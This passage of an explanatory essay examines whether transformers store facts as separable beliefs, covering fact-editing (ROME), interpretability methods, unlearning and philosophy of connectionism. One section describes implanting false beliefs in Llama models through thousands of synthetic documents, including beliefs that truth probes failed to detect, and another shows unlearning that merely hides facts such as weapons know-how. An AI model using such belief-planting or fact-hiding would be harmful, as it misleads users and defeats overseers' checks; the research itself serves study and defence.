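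*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to feed-forward layers, to explain an earlier finding that the number of facts language models store grows with their size at the best possible rate. If each of F questions has V possible answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts, so a memory that can store any of them needs at least F log₂ V bits. Garcia and colleagues constructed a simple feed-forward layer that stores F facts in a number of weights proportional to F log F. This matches this minimum up to a constant factor when the number of possible answers grows in proportion to the number of facts.

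To store the same number of facts, the earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed between 10 and 104 times as many weights as Garcia and colleagues' best construction. That construction still needed six to ten times as many weights as a layer trained on the same facts in the ordinary way.

They also found that a layer that gives the right answer to each exact key will often still fail inside a transformer unless the right answer scores well above the alternatives. This is because attention supplies the key and mixes in some information from other tokens. The need for a clear margin limits how tightly a model can pack its facts.

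The type of feed-forward layer seems to have little effect on how many weights a model needs to store facts. In artificial recall tasks, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) found that two common types needed almost the same number of weights to reach 99% accuracy. How the model represents the subjects has a larger effect. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a layer for subject vectors that do not overlap, which uses three hidden units for each pair of subject and possible answer. Far fewer weights are enough if the vectors may overlap.

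A transformer need not store any facts in its feed-forward layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which each subject's starting vector contains its answers to every relation, stacked one above another. The feed-forward layer only selects the answer for the relation in the prompt. Each fact therefore has its own place, as a defender of separate beliefs would want. But the construction is a mathematical demonstration of what a transformer could do, and the subject's vector has to grow with the number of relations.

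These results show that training strongly favors storing facts in shared weights, and that this sharing need not cause many errors. None of them measures how much two particular facts overlap in the weights of a commercial language model.

### One set of weights, many ways to divide it

Garcia and colleagues proved something that looks even closer to the hidden code. Take a feed-forward layer without the constant b, and a list of F inputs x₁ to x_F for which the layer gives the outputs y₁ to y_F. For any input z, the layer's output is exactly

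(1/F) × (y₁K(x₁, z) + y₂K(x₂, z) + … + y_F K(x_F, z))

where K measures how similar two inputs are in the hidden activations they produce, corrected for overlaps across the whole list. If the list contains the stored facts, this is a sum with one term for each fact, like the four-weight memory.

However, the proof requires only that the inputs on the list produce sufficiently varied hidden activations. A long list of nonsense sentences would also work, with each sentence paired with whatever the layer outputs for it. Two people with different lists would divide the same layer differently, and both divisions would reproduce the layer's behaviour exactly.

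The four-weight memory had the same problem, since a single fact with a suitable key could have produced the same totals as three. So writing shared weights as a sum of separate facts is too easy to be good evidence of separate beliefs. A defender of separate beliefs has to show that one way of dividing the weights into facts is better than the others because of how the network works.

### More directions than dimensions

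Researchers looking for separate parts have often studied activations instead of weights. They use the word *feature* for something the model represents about its input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. A common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues (2022) with finding that models represent far more features than they have neurons, which is called feature superposition.

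A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Take random vectors like the keys above. The chance that two of them have a dot product larger than ε in size is at most 2e^(−ε²n/2). Among N such vectors there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is no more than

e^(ε²n/4)

then the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than one. Some set of N vectors must therefore have no such pair. With 10,000 dimensions and an allowed overlap of 0.1, this gives at least e²⁵, or about 72 billion directions.

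A model can use so many directions only if few are active at a time. Suppose k features are active at equal strength in n dimensions, and a later part of the model measures one of them by taking a dot product with its direction. The others disturb the measurement by about √(k/n). If 100 features are active in 10,000 dimensions, the disturbance is about 0.1, against a signal of 1. If 34 million were active at once, the disturbance would be about 58, and the signal would be lost.

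A fact stored in the weights contributes to them even when the input doesn't involve it, whereas a feature contributes to the activations only when it is present in the input.

### Looking for parts in the activations

The main methods take apart different things, and the parts they find also differ in kind.

| Method | What it takes apart | What a part usually is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | A concept | The Golden Gate Bridge |
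| Probes that bind concepts | Activations | A proposition stated in the prompt | Greg lives in Italy |
| Weight decomposition | Weights | A mechanism | A response to words like "and" and "or" |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce a model's activation vectors through a very wide middle layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. Each unit in that layer stands for one direction in the model's activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the best-known case, in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning people could understand, although Claude itself made that judgment.

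One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers strengthened the corresponding direction, Claude brought up the bridge when answering unrelated questions. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat this as good evidence that the feature is real, because it responds to the bridge, its strongest responses are only to the bridge, and it affects what the model does. They also note doubts about the method. For example, an autoencoder may split one real feature into several or pick up statistical accidents.

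Even a perfect autoencoder of this kind would mostly find concepts. The concept of the bridge is part of both the belief that the bridge is orange and the belief that it is green. Chalmers thinks a few units may stand for whole propositions, but he calls it "out of the question" that every proposition has its own unit. A person can believe, and a model can state, far too many propositions for that.

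Some probes come closer to extracting propositions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the input from a model's activations. Chalmers describes a method from Feng and colleagues (2024) for texts about who lives where. One probe picks out names such as Greg, and another picks out countries such as Italy. A third matches names to countries using the values that the vectors of connected items share in a particular part of the activation space. Together, the probes produce a list of propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, though the method works only for kinds of statement that its designers chose in advance.

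The 1990 reply about passing states applies to both methods, because the pattern for Greg living in Italy exists only while the model is processing a text about Greg. Chalmers likewise places active attitudes in a network's activations and standing attitudes in its weights.

A defender of separate beliefs might answer that the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge is always available, even when nothing is activating it. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that a feature becomes visible in the activations but is encoded in the weights and biases, which dispose the model to produce that activation in response to certain inputs. This is correct, but Ramsey and colleagues had already considered the dispositional proposal and objected that such dispositions are not separate from one another. Propositions raise a further difficulty, because the scheme that binds Greg to Italy can just as easily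 bind him to France, so a lasting ability to form a pattern does not amount to a belief. A standing belief needs something lasting that favours Italy over France when no prompt supplies the answer, and in a transformer that can only be in the weights.

### Taking the weights apart

Methods that decompose the weights directly are recent. They look for *components* that add up to the model's weights, as the rows of the four-weight memory's table added up to its totals. A component may contribute a negative number to a weight that is positive overall. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which seeks simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Each component was as large as the whole model, so the method needed too much memory for all but small networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a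 successor that uses much smaller pieces. The successor also trains a separate function to predict which pieces matter for a given input, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

Each piece in the newer method is a matrix formed from two vectors, a direction that the piece reads from its input and a direction that it writes to its output. An associative memory stores each fact in this form, as a value multiplied by a key, so the method could in principle find facts if a model stored them that way.

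*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a small but complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. This version required that the pieces that don't matter for an input be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, with little effect on the output. During training, an automatic adversary searched for the combinations that changed the output most.

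This requirement rules out arbitrary divisions. Without it, one could invent a separate piece for every training text, count only that piece as important for that text, and reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. The result would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about how the model works. Such pieces fail the requirement because they interfere with one another when several are switched on together.

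The decomposition could have used 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were ever important, and about 205 mattered at a typical token. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the process with room for more pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, which suggests that it depends on the model and not just on the method's settings. Many pieces had recognisable functions. One responded to conjunctions, and several responded to the first character of an emoticon. Changing the output of one emoticon piece made the model tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

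The separation was far from complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces their method classified as important, the model's predictions became about as poor as they had been 12% of the way through its training. Removing supposedly idle pieces chosen by a short adversarial search did moderate damage, but a search sixteen times as long found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can exploit tiny interactions that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

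These pieces last as long as the weights do, so the objection about passing states does not apply to them. But they are mechanisms, things the model does in response to a kind of input, and the main examples concern grammar, pronouns, brackets and emoticons. That may be partly because a model this small stores relatively few facts and Bushnaq and colleagues examined only a few of its behaviours.

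*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended weight decomposition to larger models, including Qwen3 with eight billion parameters. Its method learns weight components and activation features together, so that each component is tied to a feature it reads or writes. To test whether the components had clear meanings, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth taken from a different component, then asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The model succeeded 57% of the time with their Qwen3 components and 22% of the time with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

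That comparison covered only one weight matrix in each of three models, and Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves. Their method trains components to reproduce a matrix's output on real inputs but, unlike the other method, does not require them to add up to the matrix or to be removable in any combination. It therefore gives weaker evidence that the components are the parts the weights are really made of, even though it works better on large models.

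Cao and colleagues found something close to a stored fact in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. One component responds to the names of American broadcasters such as NBC, ABC and Fox, and passes information to a second component, which writes features connected with news in general. Together the two seem to store something like the information that these companies are in the news business. A person could forget this about Fox and still remember it about NBC, but removing either component would presumably affect the information about both broadcasters. Cao and colleagues found the same coarseness elsewhere in GPT-2, where one component represented "the word after a name" but none represented "the word after John". They suggest that a finer decomposition might separate such cases. So far, nobody has used one of these methods to divide a language model's weights into parts that each hold a single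 proposition.

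## Adding, changing and removing one fact at a time

According to common sense, a person can lose one belief, as Henry did with the car keys, and keep all the others. The four-weight memory can also lose one fact and keep the rest, even though each of its weights helps store many facts. A small change to the memory's keys shows when it can no longer do this.

### Deleting a fact from the four-weight memory

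The memory holds three facts in the weights w = ½(3, 1, 1, −1). Subtracting the second fact's key, k₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), leaves

w = (1, 1, 0, 0)

and the three questions now get these answers:

w · k₁ = ½(1 + 1) = 1
w · k₂ = ½(1 − 1) = 0
w · k₃ = ½(1 + 1) = 1

Every weight has moved by ½, but the memory has lost only the second fact.

The deletion is clean because the keys are orthogonal. Suppose instead that a memory holds two facts whose keys, a and b, each have length 1 but have a dot product of c. If both values are 1, the weights are a + b, and each question gets the answer 1 + c, where the c comes from the other fact. Subtracting b to delete the second fact changes the answer to the first question from 1 + c to 1, and the second question still gets c. Both effects are negligible if c is 0.01. If c is 0.9, the second question still gets an answer close to the stored value of 1, so the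 deletion has hardly removed the fact.

Whether a fact is separable therefore depends on how much its key overlaps with other keys, not on how many weights it is spread over.

A more careful deletion can get around some overlap. The vector

u = (b − ca)/(1 − c²)

has a dot product of 0 with a and 1 with b. Subtracting (1 + c)u therefore brings the second answer down to 0 and leaves the first exactly where it was. But this requires knowing a as well as b, and it gets expensive as the keys get closer. The length of u is 1/√(1 − c²), which is about 7 when c is 0.99, and a change that large will disturb other cues. If there are many more keys than weights, there is generally no direction that avoids all the others.

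### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the same algebra to transformers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a method they called *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times.

1. The model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its activations.
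2. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". This destroys much of the information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one of the recorded vectors, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that vector carried information that mattered.

They did this for 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

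Tracing restores activations, so it doesn't by itself show which weights hold the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore went on to change the weights, with a method called ROME, for "rank-one model editing". It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as an associative memory that turns keys into values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a value. The key k∗ is the average of the layer's hidden activations at the end of the name "Space Needle", taken over a set of short random texts that end with the name. An optimisation procedure then searches for a value v∗ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it there, without much changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

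Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ gives exactly v∗. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ does the job that u did above, turning the change away from directions that other keys use. For any other key x, the layer's output changes by

(v∗ − Wk∗) × (C⁻¹k∗ · x) / (C⁻¹k∗ · k∗)

The fraction at the end corresponds to c. When it is close to zero, the edit has almost no effect on x, even if the edit changed every number in the matrix.

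To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. The table shows results on 2,000 of these statements for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last shows how often it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects, whose answers the edit should not have changed.

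| Method | New answer, edited prompt | New answer, rephrased prompts | Right answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new answer, but the model then gave that answer for nearly everything similar. Limiting the size of the change stopped this spread but also cut the transfer to rephrased prompts by about half. ROME did well on all three measures. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister. It still wrongly placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

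By this test, ROME comes close to changing one fact and nothing else, but the test leaves out a lot. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. The edits also often fail to change facts that follow from the edited one. For example, a model that puts the Space Needle in Paris should also put it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts of this kind.

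Repeated edits cause a different problem. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives mathematically that each new edit can interfere with the model's original knowledge and with earlier edits, by an amount that depends on how much the stored items overlap. Every real language model measured had some overlap. The overlaps were centred on zero with a sharp peak and heavy tails, so most pairs of items hardly disturb each other and a few disturb each other a lot. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations among a model's internal representations, which can differ from the relations people see between facts. When Henry loses a belief, he may lose a few others that follow from it, whereas an edited model may lose some that merely have similar keys.

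### Editing a fact somewhere else

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, around the layers that tracing had identified, and took this as evidence that the facts were stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 individual facts that GPT-J already got right. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to each of several layers and how well a ROME edit worked at that layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit to that fact should work best at the layer tracing points to most strongly.

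Edits did not work better where tracing had found a stronger sign of the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In every case, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

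Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible, since in the residual stream a large enough push towards "Paris" will outweigh several smaller ones towards "Seattle". If so, the old fact may still be in the edited model. As they stress, the experiments don't undermine tracing as a method for finding where activations carry a fact. But they weaken the argument from editing to separate beliefs. A successful edit changes one answer by itself, but that doesn't show that the edit replaced a separate item the model had for that answer.

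### What else a believer would change

A reasonable person who learns something new often changes other beliefs too, so it is odd to judge an edit by whether it leaves everything else alone. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing a model's facts is a case of what philosophers call belief revision and inherits that subject's unsolved problems. For example, if someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether they should conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. It is also unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese if the moon were made of it. Even in easier cases, the right response depends on what else the believer thinks, and developers of editing methods had not tried to find this out about their models. So for most edits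 to an ordinary language model, nobody can list every answer that should change.

Hase and colleagues got around this by building a small world in which the right revisions are known. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things, partly from the database Wikidata, and built in dependencies between facts, such as where someone studied affecting their likely job. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that a rational believer should assign to each statement after an edit. In one of the 5,000 test cases, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had been educated. According to the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

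The edits always took hold, and the model's answers about other people and things hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed a second answer about the same subject, the model gave the new second answer only 1% of the time. In the Coates example, it did not even label the statement about her new education "true".

This was a small model, and it may have memorised each person's job separately without learning the link between jobs and education. Even before anyone edited it, it had not learned how "not", "and" and "or" work. So the experiment can't show that edits would fail to spread in every model. But Hase and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that edits will spread. Training on a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise its view of the world, so it is unclear why a few more steps of the same training should produce a rational revision.

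The result is mixed evidence for separate beliefs. The new fact about Coates's education is about as separate from everything else as it could be. But common sense also predicts what a belief will do from its content, and a state that changes one answer but has almost none of the expected consequences fails that part of the definition. People miss consequences too, like the person who knows where the keys are and searches the bedroom anyway, but they don't miss nearly all of them. A memory that holds beliefs needs its facts to be separate enough to be added or removed individually, and connected enough to lead to the right conclusions.

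### Facts implanted through thousands of documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant facts that do have consequences. They chose 24 false statements that ranged from plausible news ("Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in Jan 2025") to plainly wrong physics, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each statement, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a more recent method that also edits weights by treating them as a store of keys and values.

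One of the false statements was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, safety procedures for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. They also tested whether the model would keep to the false statement when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they had a second model argue against the statement over four turns of conversation.

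Models trained on the documents used most of the implanted facts in all of these tasks and mostly kept to them under pressure, though they did worse with the plainly absurd ones. Prompted models also used the facts but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, but the comparison is a little unfair because it is designed to change single associations and had to work from a long story cut up into sentences. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same depth from a prompt by training a model on documents that each come with a list of the facts they assume. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model still gave up the beliefs more easily when challenged in conversation than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

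Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. They then trained probes on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and tested them on topics the probes had not seen. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. For the falsehoods they missed, the probes found no direction in the activations that separated them from real knowledge.

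This is the best evidence so far that one can add a fact to a transformer and have it behave like a belief, but the false answers usually began to appear only after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for the tests of consequences. The descriptions spelled out some implications of the false fact, so the documents may have taught the model a few of those consequences directly rather than leaving it to infer them.

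A well-connected fact may not need a complicated change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues got strong results even when they restricted the change in each adjusted matrix to rank one, the form of a single key multiplied by a single value. They needed ten passes through the documents to do this, instead of one.

Models also used some of the implanted facts inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Without precautions, implanted facts also came up in unrelated contexts. After training on false documents about the drug Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The web pages in the training mixture and a special tag at the start of each false document greatly reduced this problem, but did not quite return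 the model to normal. In a small model trained without these precautions, traces of the implanted fact appeared in the activations even on unrelated web text.

### How one strange sentence spreads

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this kind of leakage for single short texts. In each of 1,320 experiments, they added a different text, containing one of twelve keywords, to otherwise normal training for 20 to 40 steps. One text said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. An earlier report, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), found the same effect with numbers. A model that learned that mammals arrived 79 million years ago also used 79 for their running speed.

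To score the leak, Sun and colleagues took a set of unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and computed

S = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

The best predictor of this score was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Keywords leaked when that probability was below about one in a thousand and leaked little otherwise. The pattern held in three families of models (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama), and with PaLM 2 it appeared after only three exposures to a text. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

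Error correction in the small memory suggests an explanation. It adds the key multiplied by the error, so the answer to another cue that overlaps the key by c shifts by c times the error. A surprising answer produces a large error and therefore a large leak, and prompts about colours presumably have similar keys. If this were the full explanation, the leak should grow in step with the model's learning of the text. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

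They also found, by accident, a way to remove most of the leak. They trained the model on a text, ranked the changes to its parameters by size, and undid the largest 8%. In PaLM 2, the leakage score fell by a median of 96%, while the model still recalled the text almost as well as before. Results were similar in the other two model families. This is good evidence that a fact and its unwanted effects can largely be separated, even after ordinary training has mixed both into the same weights.

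In a companion experiment, Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of the changes in PaLM 2. The model still remembered the text, and the leak remained. Since the model could recall the text either from the largest changes alone or without most of them, one short text had apparently left more than one trace sufficient for recall.

### Facts removed and facts hidden

Deleting a fact is harder to verify than adding one, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. *Unlearning* methods are meant to make models forget chosen information, such as how to build weapons. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict standard for removal. By this standard, a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 only if nobody could tell from the resulting weights whether the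 model had originally learned 1948 or 1949.

Their test uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 questions), and then tested it on the remaining 157. Because the retraining gives no information about those 157, any accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights.

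Deeb and Roger tested three methods of removing facts from Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. One trains the model to assign the facts lower probability, one disrupts its activations on the targeted topics, and one trains it on wrong answers. For facts from the model's original training, retraining brought accuracy on the held-back questions back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the information had remained in the model. To check that the retraining itself was not teaching the answers, they took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the held-back birthdays never exceeded 31.2%.

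Adding a dial to the four-weight memory shows how relearning some facts can bring back others. The dial is a single number that multiplies the memory's output and is normally set to 1. Turning it to 0 silences all three facts without changing the four weights. Retraining on the first two facts will turn the dial back up, which also brings back the third. If someone had subtracted all three keys instead, the third fact would have stayed lost. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that the unlearning methods mostly did something like turning a dial, which affects a whole group of facts together.

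However, the test can show only that facts were hidden, not that they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different way, relearning some of them might not reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to produce such a case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others, but retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. They caution that more natural cases might behave differently.

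In one notable exception, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35% when the model had learned the invented birthdays through recent fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, how separable a fact is depends partly on how the model acquired it, and removing an implanted fact is little evidence that an old one can be removed.

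*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found similar results with six unlearning methods. Either emphasising the relevant keywords in a prompt brought back the "forgotten" knowledge, or the method did widespread damage to what the model knew.

A transformer's facts may still be separable. Subtracting a fact from the small memory requires its exact key and value, and nobody has these for a fact that a language model learned from trillions of words. But the unlearning results do show that a missing answer is weak evidence of a missing fact. Similarly, a person who can't produce a name may have forgotten it or may only be unable to bring it to mind. Common sense treats these as different conditions, and the retraining test provides a way to measure a similar difference in a network.

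### Memories with separate slots

Engineers can also reduce the sharing by design. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses transformers in which *memory layers* replace some of the feed-forward layers. A memory layer holds a pool of slots, each with its own key and value. In models with billions of parameters, the pool typically has between one million and 100 million slots. For each token, the layer looks up the few slots whose keys match best. To make this fast, it splits each key in half, so that two lists of 1,000 half-keys are enough to address a million slots. A single token uses between 0.0002% and 0.03% of the memory's parameters.

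To teach the model something new, the training procedure changes only the slots that the new material uses heavily but the original training data rarely used. It freezes the rest of the model. The chosen slots correspond to directions in the small memory that few other facts depend on.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to add such layers to an already trained model. In tests with trivia questions, updating only selected slots let the model learn quickly with little forgetting. Fine-tuning the whole model taught it less and made it much worse at school mathematics problems. Updating selected slots still involved a trade-off between learning and retention, which varied with the task and the rule for choosing slots.

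A slot is not itself a belief, because one fact may use several slots, several facts may use the same slot, and the frozen parts of the model still have to interpret whatever the slots supply. But facts share parameters much less than in an ordinary feed-forward layer, and learning new material changes only a small, known set of parameters. A language model with memory layers may therefore nearly fall outside the class of networks that Ramsey and colleagues targeted, at least for facts it learns after the layers are in place.

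## Whether one stored belief can act while another stays idle

Henry's case requires only that a memory can lose one fact at a time. Clouseau's case also requires individual efficacy, meaning there is a definite answer as to whether his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel led him to realize the butler was lying. Ramsey and colleagues denied that there could be such an answer for a network with shared weights, because many of the same weights are at work whatever the network is asked.

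### The missing premise

According to Egan, Ramsey and colleagues argued that because a distributed network has no separate parts for individual propositions, the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role. She objected that this follows only if a representation must be a separate part to have effects, and they never argued for that. They would have had to show that distributed representations are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have causes but no effects of their own. The connectionists who study such representations generally treat them as having effects.

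Egan then supposed, for the sake of argument, that the laws of a connectionist theory never refer to the particular pattern that makes up a belief. She thought beliefs could still be causes. Geneticists correctly say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though biochemistry probably doesn't need a separate category for that gene's exact chemical structure. Something can be a distinct cause in one science and an arbitrary-looking collection of parts in the science below it.

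This is a good objection to the argument as she states it. But the sickle-cell gene does not share all its material with the gene for some other trait, whereas Clouseau's belief about the train may share all its weights with his belief about the hotel. Forster and Saidel's summary in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* includes the extra premise that the argument needs, which is that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too.

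Two things that share material need not always act together. In some viruses, one stretch of genetic material belongs to two genes, and where the reading starts determines which protein results. So the premise that beliefs with shared storage must act together needs support from something particular to networks.

The rival view, that the mind stores sentences, also has trouble here. Egan pointed out that the mind cannot store a sentence for everything a person believes. Nobody stores one saying that kangaroos don't drive trains, for example. Defenders of the view therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores explicitly, from the rest, which a person is only disposed to arrive at. Egan added that they had not explained how a belief of the second kind could come to play a part in anyone's thinking. If individual efficacy is a problem for shared weights, it is also a problem for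 most beliefs on the stored-sentence view.

### Clouseau with four weights

*A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) quotes a passage in which Clark compares shared storage to a vat of ink. One way to store sentences is to write each on a slip of paper and keep the slips in a drawer, where they are easy to use one at a time. Another is to assign each sentence a pot of coloured ink and tip all the pots into a vat of water, but then it is hard to see how anyone could use the colours separately.

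Dyes dissolved in the same vat can still act separately, depending on the light that shines through them. A red dye absorbs green light and lets red light through. If someone shines light through the vat at a wavelength that only one dye absorbs, the amount that comes out depends on that dye alone, even though every drop contains the others too.

The four-weight memory works the same way. Let its first fact be that the morning train is out of service, its second that the village hotel is closed, and its third that kangaroos are marsupials. With the same keys as before, the weights are w = ½(3, 1, 1, −1). When a cue k arrives, fact i contributes

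vᵢ(kᵢ · k)

to the answer, and the answer is the sum of these contributions. A stored fact is therefore idle exactly when its key is orthogonal to the cue.

Suppose Clouseau concludes the butler is lying whenever the answer reaches 1, and the cue stands for what he has in mind as he considers the butler's story. The table shows three possible cues.

| Cue | From the train fact | From the hotel fact | From the kangaroo fact | Answer |
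|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½(k₁ + k₂) | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

These are the three possibilities common sense allows. He reasons from the train, the hotel, or both, and reaches the same conclusion each time. The memory never changes, and the first two cues each use all four weights. Ramsey and colleagues could make no sense of this kind of switch, but here the size of each belief's role can be expressed as a number.

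Someone might object that the hotel fact is not idle when the cue is k₁, because it still affects the output through each weight and these effects only cancel out. It put ½, −½, ½ and −½ into the four weights, and the cue multiplies each of these by ½, so its contributions to the output are ¼, −¼, ¼ and −¼, which add up to zero. The objection has some force, because the cancellation can fail. If the first weight breaks, the hotel fact contributes −¼ to the answer about the train.

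But as long as the memory is intact, the output depends only on the total, and deleting the hotel fact leaves the answer at exactly 1. Whether there is anything to cancel also depends on how one describes the memory. One can list its dot products with the three stored keys and the unused fourth key, which are 1, 1, 1 and 0, instead of its four weights. Either list can be worked out from the other. In these terms the cue k₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0), and it multiplies the hotel fact's 1 by 0, so there is nothing to cancel.

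### Forster and Saidel's network and Ramsey's reply

Forster and Saidel offered a network as a counterexample to the premise about shared units and connections. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though that representation is distributed. They meant it to show that distributed representations can also act separately.

Ramsey replied that the counterexample equivocates, because some features of their model are causally discrete and others are truly distributed, but none are both. He was more inclined to agree with their separate criticism of the 1990 paper's claims about projectable predicates.

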